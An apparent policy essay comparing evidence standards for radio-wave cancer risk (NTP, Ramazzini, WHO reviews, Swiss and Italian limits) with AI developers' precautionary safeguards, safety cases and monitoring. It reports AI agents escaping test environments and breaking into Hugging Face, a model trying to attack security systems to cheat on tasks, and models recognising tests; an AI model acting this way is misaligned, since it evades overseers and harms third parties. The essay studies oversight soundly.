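Belyaev and colleagues regard the two studies as confirming each other, since both found the same rare tumour in male rats. But when a later review estimated the dose at which an extra 1% of animals would develop the tumour, it got 1.92 W/kg from one study and 0.177 W/kg from the other, with margins of error that don't overlap. The Ramazzini rats lived out their natural lives, which may explain part of the difference. One or both results may also have arisen by chance.

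### The Japanese and Korean replication

Teams in Japan and Korea then tried to check the NTP's result. Each team used three groups of about 70 male rats, of the same strain as the NTP's. One group was exposed to a 900 MHz CDMA signal at 4 W/kg, a "sham" group lived in identical chambers with the signal off, and a third lived in ordinary cages. Exposure began before birth and continued for two years. The teams shared a protocol but analysed their results separately, and published within days of each other in January 2026.

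Neither found a significant increase in tumours. Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues (2026), in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*, report these figures from Japan:

| Group | Rats | Heart schwannomas | Brain gliomas | Alive at 105 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cages | 70 | 1 | 2 | 34% |
| Sham exposure | 70 | 1 | 0 | 43% |
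| 4 W/kg | 68 | 1 | 1 | 65% |

The exposed rats again lived longer. They also ate less and weighed less for much of the study, and eating less is known to extend rats' lives. One kind of lymphoma appeared in seven exposed rats and one sham-exposed rat. That difference would be significant in a simple comparison, but it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for survival. The Korean team, in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of the carcinogenicity and genotoxicity*, found no significant difference in survival or tumours.

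The Japanese study can't refute the effect reported in the NTP study because it had a high chance of missing it. In the NTP study, heart schwannomas appeared in 3.3% of males at 3 W/kg of CDMA and 6.7% at 6 W/kg. Interpolating linearly gives about 4.4% at 4 W/kg, or three tumours in 68 rats. At that rate, a group this size would have one tumour or none about 20% of the time. To reach significance even by a lenient test, the Japanese team would have needed at least five tumours, against none in the controls, and it had less than a one-in-five chance of finding that many.

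Imaida and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out very small changes in rare tumours, and say they did not intend a direct replication. They chose 4 W/kg because the NTP's highest dose had raised the rats' body temperature. This choice made a positive result easier to interpret, but made the findings harder to compare with the study they were meant to check. *The Contribution of In Vivo Mammalian Studies* notes that international guidelines for cancer tests call for at least three dose levels. The teams used only one, so they could not look for a trend across doses.

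The teams originally planned to combine the two countries' data, which would have doubled the number of rats. Neither paper explains what happened to that plan, according to *NTP Lite* (2026), an article in Microwave News, a newsletter often critical of ICNIRP. The newsletter also reports that the Japanese team planned a group at 6 W/kg but dropped it. In July 2026, three critics wrote that these choices had "systematically biased the study toward null results" (Microwave News, *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project*, 2026). The power was low, but the teams had a defensible reason for avoiding a dose that might overheat the animals, and they still looked for cancer at 50 times the public limit.

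### What "possibly carcinogenic" means

In 2011, years before any of these results, the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B), a category below "probably carcinogenic" and "carcinogenic". IARC sorts agents by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause.

IARC found limited evidence in both people and animals. For animal studies, it calls evidence "limited" when the data suggest an effect but don't allow a definitive judgement, for example because of unresolved questions about the studies' design or interpretation. The human evidence came mainly from studies linking heavy phone use to glioma and to acoustic neuroma, a schwannoma on the nerve for hearing and balance. The NTP also found gliomas and schwannomas in rats, which is one reason its results attracted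 so much attention.

ICNIRP and IARC can reach different conclusions from the same studies without contradicting each other. IARC has a category for suggestive evidence, Group 2B, whereas ICNIRP has to decide whether an effect counts towards a limit, and evidence strong enough for Group 2B can be too weak for that.

An IARC advisory group recommended a new evaluation in 2019, after the NTP and Ramazzini results, and experts repeated the advice in 2024. IARC's director had not scheduled one by January 2026, when Microwave News published *They Kept Telling Us What To Do*. The newsletter reports that she had been waiting for the Japanese and Korean results.

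### Two reviews for the WHO

The WHO commissioned separate reviews of cancer in people and in animals. Ken Karipidis, a scientist at ARPANSA and vice chair of ICNIRP, led the human review, published in 2024. His team concluded with moderate certainty that holding a mobile phone to the head probably doesn't increase the risk of glioma, acoustic neuroma or several other tumours in adults, or of brain tumours in children.

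The animal review reached a more worrying conclusion. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 studies, including 20 that followed animals for most of their lives. It found high-certainty evidence that radio waves increase gliomas and heart schwannomas in male rats, and moderate-certainty evidence for lymphoma and for certain tumours of the liver, lung and adrenal glands. For most other organs, it found little or no evidence of cancer.

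These conclusions could both be right, because people holding phones receive very different exposures from rats whose whole bodies absorb 6 W/kg. Mevissen and colleagues write that estimating human risk from animal studies of radio waves is particularly complex because nobody knows which measure of dose matters. Both reviews still drew published letters of protest. Members of the International Commission on the Biological Effects of Electromagnetic Fields (ICBE-EMF), a group of scientists who want stricter limits, objected to the human review, and Karipidis and others objected to the animal review. Both review teams replied, and both sides have accused opponents of conflicts of interest.

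The scientists spend much of the exchange arguing about who made which mistake, but their underlying disagreements are about the quality of the data, how to combine studies, and what anyone can conclude from weak evidence.

### Are the data good enough?

The human studies have weaknesses that bias their results in opposite directions. In a case-control study, researchers ask people with and without tumours how much they used their phones in the past. Someone with a brain tumour may search their memory harder or overestimate their phone use, especially when asked which side of the head they held the phone to. Some of these studies found more tumours on the side where people said they held the phone and fewer on the other side, with no overall increase. Since phones are unlikely to protect the opposite side of the brain, faulty memory is the better explanation.

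Cohort studies avoid this problem by recording phone use before anyone falls ill, but the records can be crude. A large Danish study counted people as users if they had a phone subscription. Only 61% of subscribers turned out to be regular users, along with 16% of people without one. If phones really raised the risk by half, the study would have found

(1 + 0.5 × 0.61) ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 0.16) ≈ 1.21

or an increase of about 21%. A true increase of 20% would have shrunk to 9%. Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the letter from members of the ICBE-EMF*, give almost identical figures and describe the effect as slight. That is fair for a large risk, but an increase of 9% in a rare disease is hard to detect. Critics consider the Danish study too flawed to include at all.

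ICBE-EMF's members preferred another analysis, in which people with more than 896 hours of calls, or about 15 minutes a day for ten years, had 1.59 times the odds of a brain tumour. Karipidis and colleagues reply that faulty memory affects the heaviest users most in case-control studies, and that the cut-off was arbitrary. They looked for a trend across all levels of use and found no significant increase in risk.

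They also point out that brain cancer has not become noticeably more common since people began using mobile phones. This is evidence against a large effect that appears within 10 or 15 years. They concede that the trend would not yet reveal a risk that takes longer than 15 to 20 years to appear, and that too few studies have followed people for 15 years or more to pool the results.

The dispute over the animal evidence is mostly about how strictly to judge the NTP and Ramazzini studies. ARPANSA objects that the pathologists knew which rats had been exposed when they first examined the tissue. Mevissen and colleagues reply that toxicologists recommend this for a first look, because a pathologist who doesn't know what normal tissue looks like in that experiment could miss subtle damage. Others can then re-examine the important findings blind.

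The German Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) makes a different complaint. Its *Spotlight on “Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer”* (2025) notes that the review marked down 23 studies for not reporting that staff didn't know which animals were exposed. The review did not mark down the NTP or Ramazzini studies, although they didn't report this either. BfS has a good point. Reviewers can defend a strict standard or a lenient one, but they should apply the same one to studies that find harm and studies that don't.

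### Averaging studies or looking for one that stands out

Most reviewers combine similar studies in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to larger and more precise studies. Mevissen and colleagues chose not to because the studies used different species, strains, signals and schedules. For each organ, they concluded that radio waves had an effect if at least one study found a significant increase or trend, whatever the others found.

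If five studies each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 studies it is 64%. A rule that requires only one positive result will therefore produce more false positives as scientists do more research. For liver tumours, BfS notes that one of five lifetime studies and none of 11 others found an increase in the tumour that the review relied on most. The review still rated the evidence as moderate.

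Mevissen and colleagues defend their method on biological grounds. Rats and mice often respond differently to the same chemical, as do males and females, so a negative result in one strain doesn't cancel a positive result in another. If one strain in five is vulnerable, an average over all five will hide most of the effect. They also criticise a 2023 meta-analysis by Pinto and colleagues, which found low or inadequate evidence of cancer, for counting every exposed group as a separate study even when several groups shared the same controls.

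Whether the glioma result is statistically significant depends on the choice of test. All three gliomas in the NTP's CDMA-exposed rats appeared at the highest dose. If three tumours fell at random among the four groups, all three would be in the highest-dose group about 1.5% of the time, so a test for a trend is significant. In a comparison of only the highest-dose group with the controls, the figure is 12%, which is not significant. ARPANSA calls the trend tenuous because a single tumour in the control group would have removed it. Mevissen and colleagues reply that standard guidelines accept either test. Both points are correct, which suggests that "high certainty" is too strong a description of a result based largely on three tumours.

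Scientists at BfS, led by Belenki, later did the missing meta-analysis, which ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026) describes. They estimated how many times higher the odds of a tumour were in exposed animals:

| Tumour | Pooled odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant glioma | 3.3 | 0.46 to 23.84 |
| Malignant heart schwannoma | 9.11 | 1.51 to 54.84 |

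An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Because the intervals are wide, the BfS team reduced the certainty from high to low. However, the interval for heart schwannomas is entirely above 1, so combining the studies weakened the claim but did not eliminate the increase. The analysis did not include the Japanese and Korean results, which would probably lower the estimate.

The dispute arose even though Mevissen and colleagues had published their protocol in advance, in 2022. They say the protocol set conditions for a meta-analysis and that no group of studies met them. The editors of the journal's special issue, some of whom helped run the WHO project, say the team departed from the protocol, which had named relative risk as its main method of comparison. Mevissen says that a WHO expert tried to take over the choice of studies and that her team had to defend itself. The team published a corrected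 version of the review in July 2026, with its conclusions unchanged.

### What weak evidence allows

ICBE-EMF made its main case against the limits in the 2022 paper by Belyaev and colleagues. Ronald Melnick, who led the writing, had earlier designed the NTP project. ICBE-EMF listed 14 assumptions that it attributed to ICNIRP and the FCC, and argued that research had overturned them. The most important assumptions are that no harm occurs below 4 W/kg and that radio waves can damage DNA only by heating it.

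Besides the rat tumours, Belyaev and colleagues cite studies reporting memory problems in rodents, damaged sperm and broken DNA at lower exposures. As a mechanism, they propose that radio waves might increase the production of reactive oxygen species, molecules that can damage DNA even if the photons can't. They cite a survey in which 93 of 100 studies of weak radio waves found such effects. If this mechanism were established, the cancer results would fit scientific understanding much better, and ICNIRP might be able to use its exception for harms with a known mechanism.

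Counting positive studies is a poor way to establish an effect. Studies that find something are easier to publish, and careless experiments can produce effects that careful ones don't. *Physiological and health-related effects of 5G-relevant radiofrequency fields* reviewed 107 experiments at 3 to 30 GHz. Most reported an effect, but 57 had a high risk of bias and only 11 had a low one. The studies with a high risk of bias found effects more often.

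ICNIRP declined the journal's offer to print its reply alongside the 2022 paper, and its then vice chair said that replying "would have cost a lot of time", according to Microwave News' *New Challenge to ICNIRP* (2022). ARPANSA responded, accusing the paper of picking studies that suited its argument and largely ignoring several major studies that found no link between phones and brain cancer. This is a reasonable criticism of the section on brain cancer, but it doesn't settle how to interpret what the NTP saw in rats.

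ICBE-EMF assessed the WHO's reviews as a whole in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025). The paper argues that most of the meta-analyses pooled too few studies, or studies too different from one another, and that they can't serve as proof of safety. It accepts the animal cancer review, the only one without a meta-analysis, and suggests using that review's dose estimates to set new limits.

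Nobody can prove that an exposure is perfectly safe, so it is more useful to ask how large a risk the evidence rules out. The two sides disagree less about this than their letters suggest. *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure*, a commentary defending the WHO project, says that the poor quality of the studies kept the reviewers from drawing conclusions with high confidence. Karipidis's team claimed only moderate certainty. BfS rejects Mevissen's ratings but still sees some indications of harm in rats at very high exposures.

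The evidence makes a large cancer risk from ordinary phone use unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against a small risk, or one that takes decades to appear. The rat studies give some reason to suspect that intense, lifelong exposure can cause heart tumours in males, but they do not show that this happens below the limits. The effect counts as unsubstantiated under ICNIRP's test because independent teams have looked for it and got different results, but a regulator who called it disproved would be claiming too much.

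### An evidence test for AI capabilities

AI standard-setters could follow ICNIRP in writing down the criteria a finding must meet before it counts. They would need to distinguish two kinds of finding, because the argument over averaging leads to a different conclusion for each.

A rule like Mevissen's, in which one good positive result outweighs several negative ones, makes sense when the finding is that a model can do something, such as break into a well-defended network without help. One verified success is enough, even if four other teams fail. Those teams may have used worse prompts or given up sooner, and an attacker needs only the method that works. A second team can check the success by examining the record and repeating the steps, which takes days rather than years.

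Other findings are about how much a model helps people on average. These are more like tumour counts, because luck affects who succeeds. One positive trial among many could easily be a false alarm, so a standard-setter should want the trials pooled. It should also want each trial to be large enough to detect a real effect. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success from 5% to 10%. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total.

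ICNIRP's exception would also support acting on evidence about where novices get stuck, without waiting for a trial of the whole task.

Registered protocols would stop a company from choosing its pass mark after seeing the score. The dispute over the animal review suggests that a protocol has to be very specific to do this. For an AI evaluation, the protocol should specify the model version, whether its safeguards are on, the tools and time available to testers, and the result that counts as crossing the threshold. It should also state which trials are similar enough to combine and what happens if two teams disagree.

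AI test results need to be replicated faster than the radio-wave results were. The Japanese and Korean results appeared more than seven years after the NTP's final reports, and an AI model would be long out of use by then. But the two teams worked at the same time, using one protocol and analysing their results separately. Two AI testing organisations could do the same in the weeks before a release, provided that the company gives both the same access. They should commit in advance to pooling their data, and include the original test conditions alongside any improved ones.

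### Which AI findings other teams have replicated

For ICNIRP, replication means that a separate team collects new data under the same protocol. No finding that a model has crossed a developer's capability threshold appears to have been replicated in this way. The closest cases fail to meet this standard for different reasons.

METR independently examined the pace of research at Anthropic, but it relied on the company's own figures and staff. Although METR could check the reasoning and make its own estimate, it could not repeat Anthropic's research.

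Trials of whether models help people with biology have given mixed results. In January 2024, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, each published an experiment in which people planned a biological attack with or without a model. Neither found a statistically significant difference. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a similar planning task as people with only the internet. Hong and colleagues then gave participants real laboratory work and found no clear benefit on the core tasks. The four teams used different models, tasks and participants, so nobody can tell whether the results conflict. Mevissen and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing their 52 animal studies.

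Written tests have been replicated more often, because any team can give the same questions to a new model. Since Götting and colleagues published their virology test, several developers have reported that their own models also beat the virologists' average. Separate teams have found that models can often detect when they are being tested. Both findings are relevant to thresholds, but neither establishes that a model has crossed one. Researchers have mostly replicated the cheap tests, while the expensive trials, which come closest to measuring danger, have each been run once.

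## Who must prove what before a limit applies

Under ICNIRP's test for evidence, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims a harm. Scientists who suspect that weak radio waves cause cancer must substantiate the effect before ICNIRP will set a limit against it. A phone maker has to meet the existing limits, but it doesn't have to prove that its signal is harmless in every other way. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each took the opposite approach with an AI model, adding safeguards because they could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

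### What a safety factor doesn't cover

ICNIRP builds caution into its limits for harms it accepts as established, but it sees "no evidence that additional precautionary measures" would benefit public health.

ICNIRP's statement that there is no evidence of a benefit doesn't show that there is none. It would still be true if exposure below the limits caused an occasional tumour and every study was too small to detect it. A safety factor might not help either, because it allows for doubt about how much exposure causes a known harm, such as overheating. If an unrelated mechanism caused harm at 0.004 W/kg, a public limit set by dividing 4 W/kg by 50 would be 20 times too high.

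ICNIRP accepts this risk to avoid restricting harmless exposures. There is a good case for this with radio waves, because researchers test for so many effects that some results will always suggest harm. A body that lowered its limits after every unconfirmed result would have to keep lowering them, even if radio waves did nothing but heat tissue.

### Stricter limits in Switzerland and Italy

Some governments restrict exposure further anyway. Since 2000, Switzerland has applied ICNIRP's reference levels wherever people can go, and a stricter limit in homes, schools, hospitals, offices and playgrounds. In those places, a single mast may produce no more than 4 V/m if it transmits at around 900 MHz, 6 V/m at 1,800 MHz and above, or 5 V/m if it uses both ranges.

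In 1998, Italy set a general limit of 20 V/m for most mobile phone frequencies and a limit of 6 V/m for buildings where people spend at least four hours a day. It raised the second figure to 15 V/m in 2024. Since power density depends on the square of the field, these rules are stricter than they look:

| Limit at 900 MHz | Electric field | Power density | Compared with ICNIRP |
|---|---|---|---|
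| ICNIRP | 41 V/m | 4.5 W/m² | – |
| Italy, general | 20 V/m | 1.1 W/m² | 4 times lower |
| Italy, occupied buildings, since 2024 | 15 V/m | 0.6 W/m² | 8 times lower |
| Italy, occupied buildings, before 2024 | 6 V/m | 0.1 W/m² | 47 times lower |
| Switzerland, sensitive places | 4 V/m | 0.04 W/m² | 106 times lower |

The 1,000-watt beam that falls to ICNIRP's level at about 4 metres would fall to the Swiss limit at about 43 metres. If a flat in the beam were closer than that, the operator would have to cut the power.

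Switzerland and Italy set their stricter limits as a precaution, without deriving them from a dose known to cause harm. Swiss environmental law requires polluters to reduce emissions as far as is technically feasible and economically acceptable, even if nobody has shown that the emissions are dangerous. Officials therefore asked how low operators could go while still running a workable network. Italy's 2001 framework law also invokes precaution, and the limit for occupied buildings is meant to guard against possible long-term effects. Under rules like these, an operator who wants a higher limit has to argue about cost, because nobody can prove that 10 V/m is perfectly safe.

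The main drawback of strict exposure limits is that networks need more masts. A Swiss government working group reported in 2019 that building full 5G networks under the existing limits would take many thousands of additional antenna sites and billions of francs. Swiss mobile networks have still done well in independent comparisons, so a rich country can evidently have both strict limits and good coverage.

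Nobody has measured a health benefit from the stricter Swiss and Italian limits. Measuring one would be difficult because most people's exposure from masts is already below 1 V/m in countries that follow ICNIRP, so a stricter limit changes little except for the few who live very close to an antenna. The two countries' rules also don't cover phones, which account for most of the radio power their users absorb. A phone transmits at higher power when its connection is poor, so a limit could increase exposure if it weakened coverage, or reduce it if it led operators to build more masts.

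In experiments published in 2005, Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz found that telling people about precautionary measures made them more worried about mobile phones, although governments sometimes hope that precaution will reassure the public. The WHO has also warned governments not to undermine science-based limits by adding arbitrary extra margins. The case for the Swiss and Italian rules is therefore that they insure against a harm that may not exist.

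### How OpenAI restricted Astra before it was sure

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was developing a model called Astra. OpenAI writes that its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

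OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level of ability. Its evidence was expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

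Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks. In one case they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escapes happened with safeguards deliberately lowered, and Astra was not involved.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, so the delay was not due entirely to precaution about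 an unproven threshold.

OpenAI used the same burden of proof on a much smaller scale in its monitoring. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under ICNIRP's rule, the activity would continue until someone confirmed the breach.

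The large training run restarted on 28 August under the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full administrator rights on a well-defended operating system.

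OpenAI said it would soon release Astra, but would at first limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, then widen access for defenders. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient partly because Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for Sol. Other layers, including automated filters, had to deal with the remaining 8.5%.

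If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent another 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker controls. One correct suspicion doesn't show that the rule is good, since a company that restricted every model would sometimes be right too. But the case shows that a suspicion can be specific and quick to check. ICNIRP has waited decades for a clear answer about cancer, whereas OpenAI was satisfied that it had one about its model in under a month. By ICNIRP's standard, which calls for independent verification, the finding might still have been unsubstantiated in September.

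### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic had made a similar decision 15 months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of safeguards against misuse and theft. The company called this "precautionary and provisional" in its announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. It had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the model knew more about such weapons than earlier ones did, so Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

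Anthropic applied its "cannot rule out" finding only to Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, the company could avoid the stricter tier only by determining that a model was far enough below the threshold. It had determined this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and did so again for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4. It also ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next tier, ASL-4.

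Anthropic could move quickly because it had already built the protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it started work on them because it expected upcoming models to be more likely to meet the threshold. The protections included automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. A large model's weights are large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

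Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 were much less burdensome than OpenAI's response to Astra. Anthropic reported that the filters needed only moderate extra computing, and it restricted only a narrow range of help with weapons. It also kept the option of removing the protections if it found on further study that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By contrast, no finding would automatically lift the Swiss limits.

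Ruling out a danger gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a capability threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, the company also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### Safety cases and strong arguments

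When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs another reason to think the model is acceptable, which it can set out in a safety case.

Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill many people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In 1988, explosions on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 workers. After a public inquiry, Britain required the operator of each offshore platform to write a safety case showing that it had the main hazards under control. The operator could not run the platform until the regulator had accepted the safety case, so an inspector no longer had to find something wrong before stopping work.

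In 2024, researchers began to adapt the idea for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments they could use:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it from causing one.
- It could cause one but can be trusted not to.
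- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

A capability threshold marks roughly the point where a developer can no longer argue that its model is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. Once OpenAI could no longer say that Astra was incapable of serious attacks, it had to argue that Astra could be controlled and trusted. Its September announcement described monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and reported a test in which models facing very hard tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is weaker evidence for trusting Astra than it looks, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

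Anthropic's current policy relies on arguments of this kind. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, version 3.4 recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover ordinary use and stolen weights. The developer will probably need to show that attackers can't reliably bypass the safeguards for long.

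Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which companies must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about its own models.

The requirement is also conditional. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument. If there is strong evidence that its competitors can all make strong arguments themselves, it commits to matching their overall reduction in risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. So although the developer is supposed to prove that a model is safe, neither commitment binds until someone proves the relevant condition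 about its rivals. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but at its own discretion.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* shows roughly what such an argument looks like in practice. Anthropic makes eight main claims about the danger that its models might act against people's intentions, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. It divides some of the claims into smaller ones and lists ways the argument could fail, such as a sudden change in ability as models grow. A critic can therefore challenge a particular claim, which is harder to do with a general assurance that a model is safe. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. That review offers little independent support, and Anthropic's policy warns that capable AI systems might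 manipulate the evidence about their safety.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

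According to 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require someone from outside the training team to look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, and OpenAI must have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermines the safety case.

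Allowing a single veto sets a demanding test, since everyone has to be persuaded, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Britain's oil platforms, by contrast, needed a regulator's approval. Even an outside check can fail if nobody takes the argument seriously. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A later review found that the people who wrote and checked the safety case had treated it as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A company that has already released several models without disaster could easily make the same mistake.

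### When the burden should shift

A simple rule can help decide who should have to prove what. A restriction is worthwhile if

probability of harm × size of loss > cost of restricting

Suppose a government is considering stricter limits on radio masts. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the present limits allow illness that would cost $1 billion in total. An AI company thinks there is a 1% chance that releasing a model on schedule would enable an attack costing $1 trillion. In each case, a restriction would cost $500 million and remove the whole risk. These figures are invented.

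| | Radio masts | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1% | 1% |
| Loss if the harm occurs | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Cost of restricting | $500 million | $500 million |
| Better choice | Don't restrict | Restrict |
| Break-even probability | 50% | 0.05% |

The break-even probability is the cost of restricting divided by the loss. For the masts, the government should wait until harm is more likely than not, which is much closer to ICNIRP's approach. For the model, the company should restrict unless it can show that the chance of an attack is below 1 in 2,000. The evidence is equally weak in both cases, and the burden of proof shifts only because the possible loss is larger.

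A company can't strictly rule out any danger, but it can state in advance how low the probability has to be before it will treat a danger as ruled out. Doing so gives "cannot rule out" a usable meaning. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave such a figure for ASL-3 or Astra, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the two companies were.

The rule needs adjusting when a restriction removes only part of the risk. If rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, one company's delay might prevent only 1% of the expected loss, or $100 million. That is less than the $500 million cost, so the company should go ahead. But if five companies each accepted the same cost and together removed the whole risk, they would spend $2.5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. This is essentially Anthropic's reason for refusing to commit alone. It is a good argument for a rule that covers everyone,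 but it also suits a company that wants to continue. Anthropic's policy slightly limits the company's freedom to use the argument by requiring approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when the argument plays a major role in a decision.

Temporary restrictions are easier to justify when the harm they might prevent is permanent. A company can't recall stolen model weights, for example, so a month's delay while it improves its security may prevent a loss that would last for years.

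### Imagined catastrophes, false alarms and abandoned rules

The most serious objection to this rule is that a large enough loss can justify any restriction. A one-in-a-billion chance of an imagined disaster costing $10¹⁸ is an expected loss of $1 billion, and anyone who wanted a stricter restriction could imagine a worse one. The same argument works for radio waves, since billions of people use phones and a tiny chance of serious harm to all of them would outweigh the cost of almost any limit.

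Part of the answer is to require some evidence before doing the multiplication. OpenAI restricted Astra because it had a description of the dangerous ability, test results that came close to it and experts who took the results seriously, not just because a catastrophe was conceivable. A company could require at least a specific threat model and a positive result on a relevant test, which would be a weaker version of ICNIRP's standard of evidence. This would exclude most imagined disasters, though it could also exclude a real danger that nobody had thought to test for.

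An analyst also has to count the losses from both restricting a model and allowing it. Keeping a strong model from defenders could lead to a catastrophe if attackers get a similar one first. Once speculative disasters count on both sides, they no longer automatically favour restriction. But the probabilities are then mostly guesses, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing which guess most affects the result.

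Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

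Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 99% of malicious tasks while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of a million tasks, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. Many of the people interrupted would be security workers trying to fix flaws that attackers want to exploit, because their requests look most like an attack.

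Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of each interruption. At an average of $10, 9,999 false alarms cost about $100,000, which is cheap if even one of the 99 attacks would have been serious. If each false alarm ends several days of work by an AI agent, the total could be many times higher. Developers can reduce the cost by keeping restrictions narrow, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, and by pausing a task for review before cancelling it.

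Companies can also drop a rule that triggers too often. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching it would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. The company had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first considered, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 had to stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from users getting round the safeguards. That may well be right, but the company changed the standard about a week before it activated ASL-3 and had to meet it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company that month for retreating from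 earlier promises.

Governments can weaken precautionary rules too, as Italy did, but they usually have to do so in public. The upper house of the Swiss parliament narrowly rejected proposals to relax the mast limits in 2016 and again in 2018, despite pressure from operators. An AI company can change a voluntary policy with its own board's approval. Amodei now wants legislation that includes requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, which would take at least part of the decision away from the companies.

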